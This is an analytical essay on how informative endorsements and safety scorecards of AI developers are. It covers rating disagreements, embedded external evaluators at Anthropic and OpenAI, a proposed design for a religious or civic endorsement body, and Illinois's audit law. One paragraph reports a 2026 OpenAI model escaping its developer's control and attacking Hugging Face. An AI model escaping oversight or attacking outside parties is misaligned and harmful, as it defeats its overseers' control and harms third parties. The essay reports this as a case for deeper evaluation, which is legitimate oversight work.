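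IBM was among the first companies to sign the Vatican's Rome Call, and Stanford gave it 95 points, the highest score in the index's history and more than twice Anthropic's. But the index measures what companies disclose, not how safely they act, so IBM's score doesn't show that the pledge attracted an unusually responsible company. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a lax risk threshold counts as much as a strict one. The top three companies on Stanford's list, including IBM, all sell to businesses, and they probably score well because corporate customers ask more questions than consumers. Neither of the other scorecards covers IBM. Microsoft, which signed the Rome Call on the same day, got 18% from SaferAI, exactly the median. One excellent score for transparency and one average score for a safety framework are very little evidence about the signatories as a group.

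Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement about Google DeepMind and Meta to scope, since they looked only at the frameworks while other raters also count safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework describes threats in more detail, and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". But scope can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's experts graded safety frameworks as a separate area, using SaferAI's own indicators and drawing on its evidence, and still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead, with a C against Meta's C−. The two raters assessed much the same thing and reached different answers, which suggests that they measured it differently. Some of the disagreement may instead come from companies revising their frameworks between the two assessments.

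xAI provides a second example. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition, lists scores on SaferAI's criteria. xAI got 40% for how it makes decisions about risk, compared with 28% for OpenAI and 13% for Google DeepMind, partly because it had named who was responsible for each risk. In 2026 the institute's reviewers wrote that xAI "lacks a defined decision-making authority". A company could name someone for every risk without giving any of them the power to stop a release, so both judgements may be defensible. But they would leave a reader with opposite impressions of xAI.

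Weighting matters more here than it did for ESG ratings because some of the scores are so close. SaferAI weights its four areas equally. If it counted risk treatment (the actual safeguards) twice as much as each of the others, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, with about 21.8% to Meta's 21.0%. First place is almost as sensitive to the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because of its governance score, 49% against 35%. If SaferAI gave double weight to identifying risks instead, OpenAI would come first with 33.0% to Anthropic's 32.6%. Anyone who cites SaferAI's ranking as proof that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI is relying on weights that reasonable people could dispute.

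### Agreement that comes from shared evidence

When several raters rank the same company first, how much their agreement should raise our confidence depends on whether they could all have made the same mistake. All three scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so a company could do well on all of them with well-written policies that its engineers ignore. The Future of Life Institute also borrowed indicators and evidence from SaferAI, so their two scorecards are only partly independent.

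Averaging scorecards reduces error less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each scorecard's error has the same variance, a standard measure of spread. If the errors are independent, the average of three scorecards has a third of the variance of one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the raters read the same documents, the average has two-thirds of the variance. If the correlation is 1, the second and third scorecards add no information.

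A company's own effort can affect its transparency score. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the seven companies that submitted reports about themselves averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. More open companies may be more willing to submit reports, or submitting one may raise the score. Anthropic scored 46 without submitting a report, so submission can't explain all the differences between companies' scores.

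There is some evidence that the agreement, at least on the top three companies, does not rest entirely on what companies write about themselves. The institute grades one of its six areas, "current harms", largely on reported incidents and outsiders' tests of the companies' models. Anthropic got a B− there, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI an F, the same order as in the overall ranking apart from the tie. Meta did worse than Alibaba and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that it beats overall.

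But this check is limited because the same experts saw all the evidence. An expert who already thought well of a company may have judged its incidents more leniently, as Berg's rater effect would predict. And the tests cover publicly available models, so they can't confirm that the top-ranked companies also have better security or would delay a release. On those questions, all three scorecards depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

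### Choosing which endorsements to show

When raters disagree, companies can also choose which ratings to advertise. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that the institute ranks it first for risk assessment, Google that it was rated more transparent than OpenAI, and Meta that its safety framework was rated above Google DeepMind's. Someone who saw only one of these claims would not know about the others.

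Suppose an endorser praises a safer company 60% of the time and a less safe one 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2, and if 30% of companies are safer, an endorsed company has a 46% chance of being one of them. Suppose instead that there are five such endorsers, who judge independently, and each company advertises a favourable verdict if it gets one. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵ for a safer company and 1 − 0.7⁵ for a less safe one, or about 99% and 83%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, and the chance that an endorsed company is safer falls to 34%. With ten endorsers, the ratio would be 1.03. The endorsers are as accurate and honest as before, but the audience learns less because nearly every company has a favourable verdict to advertise.

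Someone who knew all five verdicts would be much better off.

| Endorsers who praised the company | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the company is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.21 | 8% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.75 | 24% |
| 3 of 5 | 2.6 | 53% |
| 4 of 5 | 9.1 | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 32 | 93% |

A single endorsement can therefore mean very different things, even if the advertisement quoting it looks identical. If only one endorser assessed the company, its praise raises the chance from 30% to 46% that the company is safer. If five did and four were unimpressed, the chance falls to 8% despite the praise.

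Real endorsers are less independent than this, which makes selective display a little less harmful. If all five copied one another, a company would have one chance of praise instead of five, and the ratio would stay at 2.

Invitations and partnerships are especially easy to display selectively, because endorsers who decide against a company rarely say so publicly. If a dozen churches and charities quietly declined to work with a developer before one agreed, the public would hear only about the one that agreed. Scorecards are harder to use selectively because the rater publishes every company's result. xAI can leave its F out of its advertising, but anyone who looks up the institute's index will find it alongside Anthropic's C+.

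## Conditions under which an endorsement is informative

A developer that collects enough verdicts can nearly always find a good one to advertise, so its audience has to decide which endorsements deserve attention. The cases suggest looking for eight things: a stated claim about safety practices, access to the evidence for that claim, an endorser whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, a record of refusing endorsements, comparison across developers, provisions for the endorsement to expire or be withdrawn, consequences for the endorser if it is wrong, and freedom for the endorser to publish.

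In the table, "part" means a case partly met the condition, and "?" means public information isn't enough to tell whether it did. Failing grades count as refusals, and holding everyone to the same standard counts as comparison. For the older cases, the claim is about the quality at issue, such as privacy or pollution.

| Case | Stated claim | Evidence | Independent judge | Refusals | Comparison | Expiry | Cost of error | Can publish |
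|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican invitation | No | No | Part | No | No | No | No | Part |
| Rome Call | Part | No | ? | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | ? |
| Common Sense Media | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
| Fairly Trained | No | Part | No | ? | Part | Yes | Part | ? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Part | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | Part | No |
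| TRUSTe | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part |
| Sullivan Principles | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Kosher agencies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sustainability ratings | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
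| AI safety scorecards | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes |

These are rough judgements. Adding up a row would not give a meaningful score, because some conditions matter much more than others. The conditions come from a dozen cases, so they will fit those cases better than new ones.

### Conditions that seem necessary

An endorser needs evidence that bears on its claim. Kosher inspectors have it because they can enter the factory, but nobody has reported that Anthropic's religious guests saw how the company secures or tests its models. Inside access is necessary only for what outsiders can't test. SiteAdvisor, for example, learned a lot about websites from the outside by signing up for their emails.

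In 2026 an OpenAI model that had escaped its developer's control attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this kind of failure, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models.

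The endorsement must also exclude some companies because of how they behave. If every developer can get it, its likelihood ratio is 1. A record of refusals is the most visible proof that a standard excludes anyone, as when a kosher agency withdraws its certificate from a restaurant. But Fairly Trained may rarely need to refuse a developer, because one without licences has little reason to apply. Companies can also be refused too rarely or for the wrong reasons, as happened under the Sullivan Principles.

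To tell developers apart, an endorser must hold them to the same standard, but it doesn't have to rank them. Kosher agencies, for example, apply fixed rules and don't rank the products they certify. A fixed standard also makes it possible for every developer to fail. ISO/IEC 42001 has a fixed text, but each company sets its own risk criteria, so two certificates can stand for very different levels of caution.

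A stated claim is less essential. Even without one, the Vatican's invitation could be weak evidence of safety if its officials tended to pick companies that deserved their ethical reputations. But when an endorser doesn't say what its endorsement means, the audience will guess, and the fair trade chocolate experiments suggest that people will guess too generously. Although TRUSTe made a fairly narrow claim about privacy policies, visitors still seem to have read its seal as a sign of general honesty.

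Good claims about AI are also hard to write. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An endorser could start with a more modest claim, such as that a developer ran every test its own policy required.

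### Conditions that can replace one another

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that developers should neither choose nor pay their judges. Such independence is not always necessary, and the best evidence for this comes from kosher agencies. Food companies choose and pay their agency, but the agency has thousands of other clients, competitors that check its work and customers who notice mistakes. It seems to be reliable without independence because it has so much to lose by being wrong. Independence looks less promising as a substitute for that risk, since Korean auditors did not clearly improve when a regulator chose them.

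The solution used in kosher certification is hard to copy in AI because an endorser that is wrong about a severe risk may never find out, and a certifier with five clients can't easily afford to lose one. Repeating a random sample of the endorser's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would create some penalty for error without waiting for a catastrophe. Endorsers paid by developers especially need such checks, but independent ones would also benefit.

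A duty to report to somebody with power can partly replace freedom to publish. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the factory and the regulator, and the dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator might close them. This arrangement doesn't help customers or voters, who can only use reports they are allowed to read.

The case for making endorsements expire rests mostly on common sense. TRUSTe missed more than 1,000 annual reviews, but nobody measured whether the unreviewed sites were worse than the others. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates expire, but they don't distinguish leading developers from one another. Still, AI companies change their models so often that a two-year-old endorsement is out of date in some respects.

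The evidence for the other conditions is uneven too. Only the Gujarat experiment varied any of them at random, and it changed several at once. The evidence that endorsers need to suffer for their mistakes comes largely from the history of kosher certification, where several other things also kept agencies honest. Adverse selection has broader support, because studies of websites, chemical companies and ski resorts all found poor performers over-represented among members of lax programmes. Nobody has yet tested any of the eight conditions on AI developers.

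### What evaluators may see inside AI companies

Until recently, an endorser had to rely mostly on the developer for facts about the developer's internal practices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started receiving "employee-like access".

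The six-member METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto a report but can remove information in certain categories, according to the publication terms quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

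OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, explains its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
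|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| What evaluators may see | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
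| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether they think each one is justified | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions | How the removals affect their conclusions |

Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

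These terms fall short of what OpenAI promised. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

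A reviewer with limited access can still uncover embarrassing facts. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the bad review evidently did not end the relationship.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

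Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so METR and Anthropic may have agreed on these terms before the new ones existed.

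A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text and did not get it. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied on 4 December that a company's wish to keep secrets from competitors was no reason to refuse to share them with Parliament in confidence. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the company a week to provide a confidential copy. A church is unlikely to get such evidence on request when a parliamentary committee did not.

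### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). OpenAI isn't paying Transluce either, except to cover costs such as computing. But Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said, when it announced that arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

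Factors other than money can also make an endorsement less informative. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke all of its access. METR itself disclosed some of those ties, including that it shares an office building with employees of AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes wider connections between evaluators, the industry and the charitable foundations that fund them.

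The evaluators have written a standard for their own independence, AEF-1. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment rules overlook recent jobs at the company and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. A guest at a developer's dinner might have the same worry, but an evaluator's whole career may depend on that access.

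METR's critical review in May is some evidence that it can resist this pressure. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had expelled an evaluator and the others had remained just as critical. For now, an endorser should use these evaluators and have someone check their work, since nobody else outside the companies sees as much.

Comparing developers is a bigger problem. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on different questions and under different terms, so a worse finding at one of them might only mean that METR saw more there. METR's earlier exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more uniform. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

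The four participants were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an account by someone who ran the project. METR had to show in advance why each question mattered for risk, so it could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

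### A design for a church or civic body

Suppose a group of churches, mosques and charities has members who can think carefully about right and wrong but none who can audit a data centre. For its approval of an AI developer to be informative, the group should get its facts from technical evaluators and add its own judgement on values.

The group first publishes a few factual questions and the answers it would accept. Did the developer complete every safety test that its policy required before its last release? Who could have stopped that release, and has anyone ever done so? How many people can copy the company's most capable model, and would the company notice if one of them did? On the same day, the group sends the questions to every developer above a fixed size, including those it has never met. This prevents the group from choosing a company for being famous or friendly.

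Evaluators already working inside a company answer the questions they can. The group pays a second team, chosen at random from a list of qualified evaluators, to repeat a random fifth of the work under the same confidentiality rules. The money comes from the group's members or from a common fund that no developer controls. Members don't need to tour the company or dine with its founders, so they don't have to judge how much such contact influenced them.

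For each question, the group publishes one of three results: the developer met the standard, it failed, or the evaluators could not tell. The third result is important when a company redacts the evidence that would settle a question. The company should not get the benefit of the doubt, and the group can quote the evaluators on how much the missing evidence mattered.

The group then publishes its judgement on values separately. METR's recent work raises questions of value that engineers can't settle alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether a company that has plausibly crossed such a threshold should act as if it had depends on whether the company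 or the people it might harm should bear the burden of the uncertainty.

Honesty is another such question. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was literally consistent with that estimate, but some readers will still think it misleading. A rabbi or a consumer group is as well qualified as an engineer to judge whether a company owes the public more candour than that.

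Combining the technical and values judgements into a single verdict can make the lack of an endorsement less informative. Suppose that 30% of developers are safer, and that the technical standard passes 80% of these and 20% of the others. A developer that passes then has a 63% chance of being safer, and one that fails has about a 10% chance. Now suppose the group gives a single verdict, and half of the developers that pass the technical test fail on values for reasons unrelated to safety. An approved developer still has a 63% chance of being safer, but an unapproved one now has a 22% chance, because the audience can't tell whether it failed on technical grounds or on values.

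Approval would last six months, or until the developer releases or starts using a much more capable model. The group would withdraw it sooner after a serious breach and would clearly state the reason. The Montreal kosher agency gave its reason only in vague terms.

The penalty for a wrong verdict is the weakest part of the design. The group could publish its old verdicts beside later incidents and name the people who signed them. Many religious bodies run hospitals and schools, which could agree to buy only from approved developers, so that a careless approval would expose the group's own patients and pupils to bad products. These measures would do little to punish a mistake about a catastrophic risk, so for such risks the design has to rely mostly on the repeated checks.

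### Whether developers would refuse

A developer risks less by ignoring a church than by ignoring a government. It may also prefer a more lenient endorser, as websites preferred TRUSTe to the stricter BBBOnLine, and the church can't prevent this.

Developers have already accepted some strict examiners. Anthropic gave METR access after a critical review, and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Companies have reasons to want credible approval when customers and investors are nervous. They are more likely to accept an endorsing group that relies on evaluators who already have access, since they don't have to show their secrets to anyone new.

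If some developers accept and others refuse, the refusals are informative too. Suppose 30% of developers are safer ones, and 80% of those and 50% of the less safe ones agree to take part. A developer that refuses then has about a 15% chance of being one of the safer ones. Refusals are informative only if the group asked everyone on the same terms and published the replies, including any reasonable excuse, such as a small company's lack of staff to host a second team. If every developer refuses, the group should endorse none of them and say why.

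### Whether moral bodies have better things to do

Most religious organisations probably have better things to do than audit AI developers. A parish that feeds the poor shouldn't set up an audit programme, and the Rome Call's scientific director has a fair point when he says that evaluation was never its purpose. Religious leaders can also advise developers, criticise them and argue for laws without endorsing anyone.

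An audience may take a shared stage as a sign of approval, whether or not the host intended it. A body that doesn't want to judge safety can at least say so in the invitation and the press release. This takes almost no effort, though the experiment with organic cookies suggests it may not be fully effective. The body could also invite a competitor or a critic to the same event.

Bodies that want to make such judgements could share one programme. A joint panel could serve hundreds of congregations and charities, just as the Orthodox Union took over much kosher certification from individual rabbis. Any member that disagreed with the panel's judgement on values could still use its factual findings.

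### Audit laws as an alternative

Unlike a church, the law can force a company to open its records. Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The law covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its most significant requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). From 2028, these large developers must undergo an audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise and examine both the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The company must provide all the material the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

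This satisfies the condition on evidence much better than any existing endorsement by a moral body. Its rules on independence are closer to Gujarat's old ones. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the developer hires and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and the two may have no other financial interest in each other. But auditors could still be lenient to avoid being replaced the following year, as they were in Gujarat.

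The public will also see little of each audit. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted copy.

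Even an accurate audit may not distinguish safer developers from less safe ones. The auditor decides whether a company has "substantially complied" with the law, as Latham & Watkins put it, and much of the law concerns safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. A cautious developer and a reckless one could therefore both comply, just as both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The law therefore makes a moral body's work easier but doesn't replace it. From 2028 the group in the example could use the audits to answer some of its factual questions, and spend its money on checking what they leave out. It would still have to judge whether a compliant company should impose the risks it accepts on everybody else. A legislature could make that judgment too, but so far the Illinois law mostly covers whether companies keep their own promises.

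Better audit rules might do more for safety than any endorsement. A state could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone repeat part of their work. All three have been tried on factories in Gujarat. Churches and charities that care about AI safety could campaign for these changes without vouching for any developer.
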